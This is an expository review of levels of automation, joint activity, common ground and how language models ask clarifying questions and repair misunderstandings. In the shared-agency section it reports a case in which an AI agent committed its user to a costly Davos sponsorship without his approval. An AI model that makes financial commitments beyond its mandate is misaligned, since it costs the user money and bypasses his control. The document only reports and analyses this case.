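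Wickens and colleagues are right that this was not a proper test, and Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has yet shown the effect reliably in work of this kind. The laboratory results justify planning for worse recovery from failures when a machine takes on more, but they can't predict how much worse it will be in a particular control room, or whether a trained crew will prevent it. A fair test would use licensed crews, make the procedure software itself fail, sometimes by stopping and sometimes by recommending the wrong step, and measure the crews' performance before and after the failure.

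More recently, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied how the level of automation in the same kind of software affects workload and trust, in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*. Both matter to a crew, but measuring them is no substitute for measuring what happens when the software fails.

### The 2018 debate

The disagreement over evidence was part of a wider one about whether levels were worth keeping. In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue in which researchers responded to a paper by David Kaber, who had worked on levels with Endsley since the 1990s. Kaber accepted much of the criticism, including that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results, but wanted to refine the levels. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction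 design methods and future research directions*, summarises the proposal as detailed descriptions of people's performance, workload and awareness at each level, in normal and abnormal conditions.

The example was SAE's scale for cars. According to EE World, Kaber thought drivers at level 3 (conditional automation) should be more involved than SAE's definition implies, particularly in navigating and monitoring the road and the system. A designer could then see from the description what the driver must do at each level.

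Wickens (2017) also wanted to keep the levels. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, he argues that the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify some parts of it and add detail to others. The added detail would have to explain why people's responses sometimes change abruptly from one level to the next.

Endsley defended levels as useful but incomplete. *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. In Endsley's model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level is one of several design choices, which also include the interface. This is a partial concession to the critics, because two systems at the same level could then have very different effects.

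Others wanted designers to start from different questions. Christopher Miller thought that dividing automation into levels can reveal some causes of good and bad performance but loses details that matter for the interaction. Miller wanted people and machines to negotiate tasks based on a shared understanding. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what at one moment, but designers need to know who could do what as conditions change. Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, and preferred to ask what kind of expertise a task needs and how much uncertainty it involves. John Lee warned against "fine-tuning the single perspective of 'who does what'" and proposed mapping the network of people, machines and surroundings in which the automation works. Johnson and colleagues proposed analysing how the parties depend on each other.

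Jamieson and Skraaning criticized the levels approach most strongly, writing that it "has lost its momentum and is approaching a crisis" and asking how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly. Kaber had argued for keeping levels until something better came along, but they replied that a theory can be wrong even when nobody has a replacement. They also doubted that finer levels would help, since these would need even more data on human performance, and researchers had failed to collect enough for the coarse ones. In their view, the approach keeps researchers from asking other questions. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether the whole crew or only one member should do this. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

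Sheridan narrows the dispute by confirming, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the 1978 paper was never meant to guide designers. Kaber's later plan for combining the methods also relies heavily on the critics' work. It uses an original set of levels at the start of a project to identify possible divisions of work and roughly what might follow from each. It then uses Lee's network analysis and the method of Johnson and colleagues during detailed design and prototype testing. Kaber would still use refined levels in detailed design, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning think levels may not remain useful beyond the conceptual stage. But both sides can accept levels as a first sketch, and neither expects them to determine how a person and a machine will work together.

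### Verdicts from practice

A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in 2013 that several airlines had based their rules for pilots on a simple, rigid ranking of levels of cockpit automation. After some experience with the ranking in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that it "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which displays steering guidance) and the flight management computer in many combinations. A crew that steers by hand with the throttle on automatic isn't clearly at a higher or lower level than one that uses the autopilot and sets the throttle by hand. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

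The airlines' experience is stronger evidence against levels than a theoretical objection, because they had a reason to make the scheme work and gave it up after using it. But they used levels as operating rules, not to help engineers design the cockpit.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, came to a similar view about design in 2012. It recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. It instead proposed a framework for considering how people and machines share the work at different ranks of command and phases of a mission, and the benefits and drawbacks of each choice.

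A group of oil industry engineers working on automated drilling spent five or six meetings on the levels of automation defined by Sheridan and Verplank and by Endsley and Kaber. At a workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the drilling services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether this was the group's view, and Chapman answered that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This was an informal poll of one room, reported by an opponent of levels, so it doesn't show what the industry as a whole thinks. But the engineers had studied the idea at length and had no stake in the academic dispute.

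Car makers and regulators, by contrast, adopted SAE's scale, which Kaber cites as evidence that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the 2016 version is simple partly because it leaves out features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both act on the speed or steering that the scale covers. An agreed vocabulary can still help the industry write standards and compare products, but that doesn't mean it helps an engineer decide what a car should show its driver.

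Some designers now use levels together with other descriptions. *Designing by Degree* covers automation that adapts to fast-changing, dangerous situations. It finds that many existing scales don't match the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting that people use to plan such work. It keeps levels as part of a shared language but pairs them with team design patterns, which are diagrams of how tasks and control pass between people and machines. For the seabed arm, such a diagram could show control returning to the engineer after a veto, which the number 6 doesn't indicate.

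## What makes an activity joint?

Critics of levels of automation want designers to start from coordination, so they need an account of what coordination involves. Bradshaw and Feltovich had helped write one before they criticised the scale with Johnson. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's account of conversation to other things people do together. Two people talking have to follow each other while preparing what to say next, and find the right moment to say it, usually without a script or a leader. Klein and colleagues compared conversation with relay races, highway traffic and the coaching of high school football teams, then applied the results to machines.

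One case is a cockpit handover that goes wrong. Ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, so one wing loses lift. The autopilot keeps the wings level with stronger and stronger corrections, but nothing shows the crew how strong they have become. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly, and they may be too late or unprepared.

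### Two criteria

According to Klein and colleagues, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent. Two musicians playing a duet meet both criteria, since each listens to the other and adjusts. If they play the same piece in separate rooms, they may produce the same notes, but they aren't playing a duet because neither affects the other.

In a joint activity, each party's work must depend significantly on the other's. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then join the halves are working in parallel rather than jointly. So are army units that follow a common timetable but have no further contact. People can disagree about how much dependence is significant, and the degree of dependence can change during a job. If one researcher rewrites the introduction after reading the other's conclusion, the writing has become joint.

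People can intend to work together without being enthusiastic about it. They may do so because neither has all the necessary skills, because it is faster, because a second person catches mistakes, or because their boss told them to.

The pilot and the autopilot clearly depend on each other. How much the autopilot has to correct depends on whether the pilot gets the aircraft out of the ice, and the pilot can only decide to do so after learning of a problem. The pilot also intends to fly with the autopilot's help, but it is harder to say whether an autopilot can intend anything.

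### The convoy

Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going to a place near his home, so he can follow her. Klein and colleagues adapted this example from *Teamwork* (1991), a paper by the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque on why agents form teams.

When Bob follows Alice in a convoy, she has to drive more slowly than she would alone, avoid gaps in the traffic that Bob can't get through, and take the simple route even if a complicated one is shorter. Bob has to keep her in sight and signal when he knows where he is. Each has to tell the other before leaving the convoy.

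Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow her in his car, and Bob isn't sure that she agreed. When Alice turns down several side streets, Bob may decide that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If Bob briefly takes a wrong turn, Alice may decide that he now knows the way and go on without him. In both cases they get separated, even though each acts reasonably on what they believe.

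Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) argue in *On Acting Together* that the convoy can fail even if both drivers intend it and each knows that the other does. Alice may realise on the road that she doesn't know where Bob lives. A rational person gives up a goal that has become impossible, and neither driver's intention would stop her from speeding away. The possibility of such a discovery can cause trouble even if nobody makes one. If Bob's car develops a fault, he may hesitate to pull over in case Alice thinks that he has found his way and drives on. She may be willing to stop for him, but he doesn't know that.

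Their solution is a definition of joint commitment that allows for private discoveries. Let p be the goal, in this case that Alice leads Bob until he knows his way. Each driver must always be in one of three states, which Levesque and colleagues call having a "weak goal":

- The driver doesn't believe that p has been achieved, and wants to achieve it.
- The driver believes that p has been achieved, and wants both drivers to know it.
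- The driver believes that p is impossible, and wants both drivers to know it.

The full definition is:

joint commitment to p = MB(not p) and MG(p) and [WMG(p) until MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q)]

MB stands for mutual belief, meaning that both drivers believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. MG(p) is the mutual belief that both have p as a goal, and WMG(p) is the mutual belief that both have at least the weak goal. The letter q stands for their reason for making the trip. At the start, the drivers agree that the goal is unmet and that both want it. They can then rely on each other until both know that they have achieved the goal, that they never will, or that their reason for it no longer holds.

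So Bob can't simply turn off when he recognises his street. He no longer needs to follow Alice, but he is committed to telling her so. The definition also predicts much of what people say while working together, such as "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way, since these maintain the mutual belief that the activity is still going on.

Levesque and colleagues assume that the parties can always bring each other up to date eventually. Engineers can't assume this about an autopilot, which may lose power and be unable to send a warning. A separate device then has to detect the failure and alert the crew.

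### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues generalise what Alice and Bob owe each other into a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part in the activity and do the coordinating it requires. The parties set aside some short-term goals for longer-term ones. They may share these longer-term goals, as a relay team does, or hold them separately, like drivers who each want to get home safely. They also watch for misunderstandings and repair them, acknowledge signals and show how they understood them, behave predictably, and give notice before they drop out.

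The parties have to keep renewing the compact, and it can be weak. Members of an international peacekeeping mission, for example, may struggle to maintain it across distances and cultures. Some teams choose simple plans because they know they can't manage complicated coordination.

Someone can also withdraw from part of the compact. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. An autopilot could give a similar warning, perhaps that it can still hold altitude but may soon be unable to keep the wings level. This would help the crew more than a warning that covers only complete disconnection.

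### Three requirements

To carry out a joint activity, the parties have to be able to predict each other, share enough common ground and redirect each other.

Klein and colleagues use the word interpredictability because each party has to predict the other. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, so that both runners are close to full speed when they exchange it. If the incoming runner looks tired, the waiting runner may start more slowly. A coach can't time this from the side of the track, so the runners have to watch each other and exchange signals.

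A shared routine also lets people draw conclusions from silence. If a colleague always speaks up about problems, their silence suggests that nothing is wrong. A crew would be mistaken to reason this way about the icing autopilot, which is as silent near its limit as it is in clear air.

Predictions of this kind rest on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and have to keep repairing.

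Directability, which Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build into machines, also has to be mutual. The pilot can direct the autopilot by selecting a new heading, but the autopilot can direct the pilot's attention to the growing correction only if its designers have given it a way to do so.

Improving one of these qualities can harm another. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits may need less direction, but its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Klein warned that operators may then be reluctant to change their habits, because they can't tell how the machine will respond.

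Researchers now apply the theory to newer kinds of AI. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) used it to write a questionnaire about how cooperative a partner seems during a task. They tested this and a second questionnaire in three studies with 409 participants in total, using a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision aid. Both distinguished better partners from worse ones. But they measure people's impressions, and a crew might well have rated the icing autopilot highly until it reached its limit.

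### Handing over the aircraft

Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing joint activity into phases, each with an entry, a body and an exit. The exit is often difficult because each party needs evidence that the phase is over. Someone who presses an elevator button wants to see it light up, and a speaker looks for a nod.

In the icing case, the entry and the exit happen almost at once. The crew learn that they have to fly the aircraft at about the moment when the autopilot can no longer do so, which leaves no time for a body. A better handover might go like this:

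| Part | What the autopilot does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before dropping out | shows that its correction is growing, and how much it has left | acknowledges the warning and looks for the cause |
| Entry | asks the pilot to take over while it can still hold the wings level | takes hold of the controls and accepts |
| Body | keeps flying, and shows how much force it is using and in which direction | feels the force and gets ready to supply it |
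| Exit | releases the controls only after the pilot confirms, and signals that it has done so | confirms, then checks that the aircraft responds |

The warning comes well before the entry because the pilot may be able to get out of the ice and avoid a handover. The autopilot also has to start the handover with some correction in reserve, or it can't keep flying during the body. The designer needs another plan in case the pilot never confirms, since the autopilot can't keep control indefinitely.

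Signals only work if people notice them, and a badly timed signal can do harm. Air traffic controllers have contributed to accidents by asking pilots for information during a checklist, which led the pilots to skip critical steps. Some designers added a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but crews usually remove it because it is a nuisance. Klein and colleagues think touch signals are better. Sarter and co-workers developed some that keep pilots loosely aware of what the automation is doing without interrupting their other work.

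The parties don't have to signal everything, because four coordination devices help them know what to expect:

- **Agreement** is what the parties work out explicitly. Before entering cloud, the crew might set the amount of remaining correction at which they want a warning.
- **Convention** comes from outside the activity, in rules or customs. An airline might require one pilot to take the controls and the other to read the checklist whenever the autopilot asks for a handover.
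- **Precedent** develops during the activity. A crew that has already had one smooth handover on a flight will expect the next to go the same way.
- **Salience** means that the situation itself makes the next move obvious. A control wheel turned far to one side in level flight shows the pilot that something is wrong, and roughly what to do about it.

Klein and colleagues expect practised teams to rely mostly on salience, which needs little communication. Salience depends on something being visible, so a designer who hides the autopilot's movements removes it. Relying on precedent is risky with a machine because a crew may not be able to tell whether the software still follows the same rule as last time.

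### What coordination costs

Signalling, waiting and watching take time and attention away from the job. A typical relay covers 400 metres with four runners. If 24 runners shared the distance, each would be fresher, but they would have to pass the baton 23 times instead of three. If each pass lost a fifth of a second, the larger team would lose 4.6 seconds instead of 0.6, so its runners would have to save at least four seconds to make up the difference.

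Klein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of coordination cost, all of which can arise in the cockpit. One party may have to wait for the other, as when the autopilot holds the wings level until the pilot is ready. Managing the handover takes effort, including the effort of sending and acknowledging messages. A change of plan wastes time if one party keeps following the old plan for a while, as when the captain decides to descend but the autopilot is still climbing. Faults are also harder to diagnose when more than one party is involved. A pilot who feels the aircraft roll must work out whether ice, an engine or the autopilot is the cause.

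A designer can avoid much of the effort of communicating by making the autopilot silent. This is attractive because it causes no problems on most flights, but on a flight with ice, the crew have to do all the diagnosis at once. Klein and colleagues argue more generally that working on shared understanding early allows shorter messages later, while signaling too little makes a breakdown more likely.

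### Surgery and traffic

Klein and colleagues warn that conversation is only a partial model of joint activity, because it shows how people take turns and build something together but not how they follow a plan, obey a leader or synchronise their movements precisely. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) had difficulty using Clark's model to analyse a recorded fragment of an abdominal operation performed with a camera inside the patient. One fragment can't refute the theory, but the difficulties matter for machines because a pilot and an autopilot, like surgeons at an operating table, coordinate largely through movements and displays.

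Drivers on a highway coordinate constantly through turn signals and brake lights, although they have never met and share no goal beyond avoiding a crash. Klein and colleagues say that these drivers have a Basic Compact to follow the rules. Cohen and Levesque instead use ordinary traffic as their example of coordination that isn't teamwork, and contrast it with a convoy.

Klein and colleagues can defend their view by saying that joint activity doesn't require a shared goal, only a willingness to cooperate so that each party can reach its own goal. This broadens the theory but stretches the first criterion, because a driver who obeys the rules hardly intends to work with everyone else on the road. Cohen and Levesque draw a distinction that is more useful to designers. A driver leaving the highway should signal to the driver behind, whereas Alice should tell Bob that she is no longer leading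 him. The pilot relies on the autopilot as Bob relies on Alice, and needs the same kind of notice.

### Does the machine have to intend anything?

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an action shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example by John Searle, in which people scattered around a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A group of dancers performing in the park could make exactly the same movements. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle thinks the difference lies in their intentions.

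Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains shared intention in terms of the ordinary plans of individuals. If two people are travelling to Boston together, each intends that they both go, and that they do so partly because the other intends it too, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way. Each will keep to the plan as long as the other does, and all of this is more or less common knowledge between them.

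The accounts differ over what people owe each other when they want to stop. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, holds that nobody may withdraw from a shared activity without the others' agreement. Bratman thinks such obligations are common but not essential, since the members of a string quartet could play well together while denying that they owed each other anything. Cohen and Levesque let people give up a goal that they have achieved or found impossible, provided they tell the others. The Basic Compact likewise lets people leave if they give notice. Requiring notice is the easiest rule to apply to a machine, because an engineer can test whether an autopilot gave a warning before it disengaged.

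A machine can follow such a rule without having a mind. Levesque and colleagues note that "his" in their paper can be read as "its" for robots. Klein and colleagues report that programmers had some success with explicit models of shared intentions, which make software agents notify their teammates when one of them fails. Bratman's theory is about people, but it gives only sufficient conditions for acting together, and he accepts that other psychological mechanisms might also enable it.

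Others think something important is missing. William Clancey, a computer scientist, argued that real collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have projects of their own, and preferred to call software agents assistants. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) applies Bratman's conditions to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and concludes that they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By the next morning, the agent had agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His plan didn't include a large payment, and the agent never checked whether its own plan fitted his.

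Some philosophers would set weaker conditions for joint action. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, consider the usual conditions for intentional agency far too demanding, and propose that some artificial systems can take part in minimal joint actions. *From tools to social agents* similarly allows for asymmetric joint actions, in which the partners have different abilities. *Joint Action Without Joint Intention (or Goal)* (2026) goes further and tries to explain joint action, even between people, without joint intention.

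Johnson and colleagues claim that every intermediate level of automation is joint activity. If both parties must literally intend to work together, the claim is probably false of every autopilot now flying. It is much more plausible if joint activity requires only that the person intends to work with the machine, the two depend on each other, and the machine behaves as the Basic Compact requires. Whether such a machine counts as a teammate is still contested, as *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes, but a designer can build the warning and the handover without settling that.

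The machine's lack of intentions still causes a practical problem. Klein and colleagues conclude from the convoy that a Basic Compact is hard to arrange through an intermediary, and a pilot can arrange one with an autopilot only through its engineers. They decided long before the flight when the autopilot would give a warning and when it would disengage. The pilot has to rely on their decisions, as Bob had to rely on a friend's word that Alice would lead him home.

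## How do people and machines come to share an understanding of the work?

To act together, people and machines need common ground, a shared understanding of what is going on, as well as an agreement to cooperate, such as the Basic Compact. A pilot may intend to fly with an autopilot's help and still be wrong about which altitude it is holding. Klein and colleagues regard common ground as a process because people have to keep testing, updating and repairing what they think they share.

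### Two anaesthetists

Klein and colleagues begin with an operation to clip an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of the brain. During a quiet period, the attending anaesthetist, who was in charge, left to check on another case. The patient's heart rate then fell. The resident anaesthetist corrected it and paged the attending, but the correction made the heart beat too fast. The attending came back, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The resident replied, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic", meaning slow.

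The attending's remark showed the resident what the attending had noticed and invited an explanation. From the reply, the attending could infer that the heart had been slow, that correcting this had made it fast, and that a fast rate was safer than a slow one for this patient. They could then look for why the heart rate had fallen in the first place.

The exchange drew on all three parts of common ground. Initial common ground is what the parties bring to the activity, in this case medical training, the hospital's routines and their knowledge of each other's habits. Public events so far are what has happened since they began. The attending had missed some of these, and the resident's reply supplied them. The current state of the activity includes whatever both can see now, such as the monitors, so the attending didn't have to ask for the heart rate.

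A heart monitor has a complete record of the patient's pulse but usually no record of who has left the room, so it can't identify what a returning doctor missed. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) describes a similar limitation of chatbots. People build personal common ground through shared experiences, and communal common ground by belonging to the same group, such as dentists or French Canadians. Chatbots have no life history and belong to no community except speakers of a language, so a physicist can't tell whether to talk to one as a colleague. Clark's point about communities matters less if a chatbot handles a physicist's vocabulary well, but knowledge of physics doesn't include what happened in the laboratory yesterday.

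### What makes information shared?

Levesque and colleagues based joint commitment on mutual belief, an endless chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs that nobody could think through in full. Clark counts 30 statements in the first four steps of this chain for two people, and 340 for four people.

Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, avoids the endless chain with a definition from the philosopher David Lewis, which starts from the evidence that people have in common. A proposition p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that:

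1. Everyone in the group has information that b holds.
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

In the operating room, an attending and a resident anaesthetist standing in front of the monitor can share the knowledge that the heart is beating fast, because each sees the screen and sees the other looking at it. If the attending had instead read the same number on a phone in the corridor, both would have known the heart rate, but the resident wouldn't have known that the attending knew. Shared understanding between people and machines often fails for the same reason. A display can show a person the heart rate, but the machine may have no information about whether anyone is looking.

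People establish much of their common ground by talking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding and illustrate it with a recorded conversation. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. In Clark and Brennan's terms, his question was a presentation, and the contribution was complete only once she had accepted it by giving evidence that she understood.

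Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't just wait for a complaint. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a next remark that fits, or continued attention. They stop looking once speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. A nod may be enough for friends chatting, while someone reading out a book's number may wait to hear it repeated.

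People in conversation try to keep their combined effort low. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker gets stuck on "That tree has, uh, uh", and the listener supplies "tentworms". A machine that accepts only complete and correct commands can't help in this way, so the person has to make all the effort.

### Six ways to support common ground

Klein and colleagues list six things teams do to support common ground. Suppose the hospital installs a machine that gives an opioid painkiller through a drip. Opioids can slow the heart, so the machine reduces the dose when the heart rate falls. The table applies the six things to this machine.

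| Activity | What people do | What the machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | agree on the plan and routines before starting | show the heart rate at which it will cut the dose, and let the anaesthetist change it |
| Sustaining | add reminders and clarifications, so that others can challenge an assumption | display what it is assuming, such as the patient's weight |
| Updating | tell others about changes they didn't see | list the changes it made while the anaesthetist was away |
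| Monitoring | watch whether the others are still following | check whether anyone has responded to its last change |
| Detecting anomalies | notice signs that they no longer share an understanding | flag an order that makes sense only if the drip is still at full rate |
| Repairing | correct the mistaken belief | show the actual rate and when it changed, then look for evidence that the anaesthetist has understood |

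Preparing and sustaining are the easiest for an engineer to build, since the machine already has the information they need. Updating also requires the machine to detect that somebody has been away. The other three require some estimate of what the anaesthetist believes, which is much harder to get.

A machine can also give too many reminders. Reminders that help during a quiet period may be a dangerous distraction when a patient is bleeding. Klein and colleagues note that common ground is never perfect and that people need more of it for some purposes than for others. They also say it is worth knowing each person's workload, tiredness and sense of time pressure. A machine would need some of this information to time its reminders.

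### An alert on the joint action ladder

A message has to pass through four steps to have its effect, which Clark calls the joint action ladder. The other person has to attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. Suppose the patient's heart rate falls to 42. The machine halves the dose, sounds a tone and displays "Heart rate 42. Infusion halved." The alert can fail at any step:

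- **Attend:** The anaesthetist ignores the tone because a loose sensor set it off ten minutes earlier.
- **Perceive:** The anaesthetist sees the 42 in large digits but misses the smaller line about the infusion.
- **Understand:** The anaesthetist reads "halved" as a recommendation and halves the dose by hand, which leaves the patient with a quarter of the original dose.
- **Act:** The anaesthetist understands the message but is busy with the patient's breathing tube and can't do anything about it yet.

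Success at a higher step is usually evidence of success at the lower ones, which Clark calls downward evidence. If the anaesthetist orders another painkiller to make up for the smaller dose, they have almost certainly noticed, read and understood the alert. Reasoning in the other direction is risky. Pressing a button to silence the tone shows only that somebody heard it, so a designer shouldn't treat that as a sign of understanding. The machine could instead offer a choice between keeping the lower dose and restoring the full one. This takes a moment longer but gives better evidence that the anaesthetist knows what has changed.

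### When each party thinks the other knows

Klein and colleagues analyse a misunderstanding about a talk. Gary had given a presentation in Scotland, and his colleague Dave was going to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. She sent the slides, but Gary had also meant a separate file with an exercise for the audience. Dave didn't know the file existed, so he didn't ask for it, and Gary assumed Dave had everything. Gary discovered the mistake the day before Dave was due to leave, when he found Dave struggling to put together the missing material.

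Klein and colleagues describe a pattern they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The second person doesn't know that they are supposed to know it, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation, then interprets whatever the second does based on this mistaken belief. The misunderstanding can grow until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

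The same thing happened with more serious consequences on a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms and changed the route, with the captain's agreement and air traffic control's approval. A second control centre later put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming the centre knew about the storms, but its weather information for that area was incomplete. The dispatcher was looking after about 30 other aircraft and thought the matter was settled. The storms trapped the aircraft to the south, and when it ran low on fuel, the crew flew through them to land in Miami.

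Asking a question doesn't always expose the problem. In a flight simulator, a captain suspected that a fuel gauge was faulty but realised that a real leak would make one wing lighter. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but the first officer was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel. Asking whether the aircraft was out of balance would probably have settled it at once.

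Repeating a message back can help, but Klein and colleagues doubt that it would have helped Veronica. She would have mentioned which file she was sending only if she had been unsure, and then she could have asked. They think Gary should have explained that he wanted Dave to run the same session in Vienna. An anaesthetist can't give this kind of explanation to a machine that accepts only a dose. If the machine also accepted a goal, such as keeping the heart rate above 50 until the surgeons have clipped the aneurysm, it could flag a later order that conflicts with that goal.

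### Does common ground explain anything?

Timothy Koschmann, who studied how surgeons talk during operations, became increasingly critical of the idea of common ground. In *Dissecting Common Ground*, Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues, including Feltovich (2001), found that earlier work by Clark and Catherine Marshall provided "a useful vocabulary" but left questions open. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) called the concept "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism" and suggested that researchers describe joint activity without it.

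Koschmann, in *The Trouble with Common Ground* (2016), objects that Clark's shared-basis definition doesn't adequately explain how meaning develops for each person, step by step. Under that definition, the operating room monitor "indicates" something to everyone who looks at it, but the same fast heartbeat meant one thing to the resident, who had seen the earlier fall, and another to the attending, who hadn't. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they credit common ground whenever people coordinate well and infer its absence whenever they don't.

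Clark's 1996 account holds that people act on their own beliefs about what they share, so it allows for two people who wrongly think they understand each other. In his example, a father and son are looking at a shell on a beach. The father thinks they both take it for a snail shell, and the son thinks they both take it for a conch. Only an all-knowing observer could see that they disagree. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating grounding as a single end state. Its annotation scheme records each speaker's interpretation separately as the conversation develops, so researchers can study such misunderstandings directly.

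Understood this way, common ground is useful for finding misunderstandings, but Koschmann is right that it doesn't predict what a particular signal will mean to a particular person. An engineer still has to test whether anaesthetists read "Infusion halved" as a report or a recommendation. The ladder helps the engineer decide what to test, even if common ground is only a metaphor.

### Do language models check what people mean?

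Researchers can measure grounding in language models by counting how often the models ask questions or acknowledge what somebody has written. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took 300 conversations between people about emotional support, language teaching and charitable donations, had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point, and compared it with what the human expert had written. The model's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain a clarifying or follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In tests of other models, training on people's preferences between answers reduced these acts further. This may be because people who compare single answers tend to choose a complete answer over a question.

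*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations with OpenAI models from two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6 percent of their messages, and the models did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In comparison conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 percent of messages, so the models' low rate doesn't by itself show a problem. The stronger evidence of a problem is that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their messages to models, compared with 3 percent of their messages to human assistants, although the tasks were different.

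Misunderstandings also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, a user's message had a 12 percent chance of signalling a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation, and a 30 percent chance if the previous message had signalled one. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be harder throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Depending on the request, a good reply would ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent, while random choice would score 33 percent. The models scored 96 percent on requests that needed only an answer and 2 percent on the rest. A separate program that predicted when to ask raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 54 percent. The improvement may be smaller in ordinary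 use, because the researchers had used the same kind of program to select the test requests.

Later models still tend to answer without first asking for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11 percent of such cases.

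Zhang and colleagues also showed that training can change this. They took complete requests, such as one for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications, and removed details until only "Help me work on this article" remained. They mapped out possible conversations and rewarded each question for the missing details it recovered and for the quality of the answers it could lead to. The trained model recovered missing information for over 88 percent of the vague requests and didn't ask too many questions about complete ones. However, a simulated user that always had the missing details answered the questions. Real users may not know what they want, or may lose patience.

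A useful test must also penalise unnecessary questions. *Pardon?* (2026) does this for models that take speech as input by masking parts of a recording. If the missing words are essential, the model should ask about them, but if the model can still answer the question without them, asking for clarification counts as a failure.

### Can they repair a misunderstanding?

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 maths problems, about half of which had no answer. The models recognised between 18 and 45 percent of the unanswerable problems. The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct, and suggesting the wrong answer 36.

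GPT-4o kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers, however the researchers asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its answers more readily. On unanswerable problems, it corrected between 34 and 46 percent of its mistakes after the two neutral questions. But when the researchers suggested 36 as the answer, it corrected only 13 percent and often gave a new wrong answer. A user therefore learns little from challenging either model, because GPT-4o may keep a wrong answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may accept a wrong correction.

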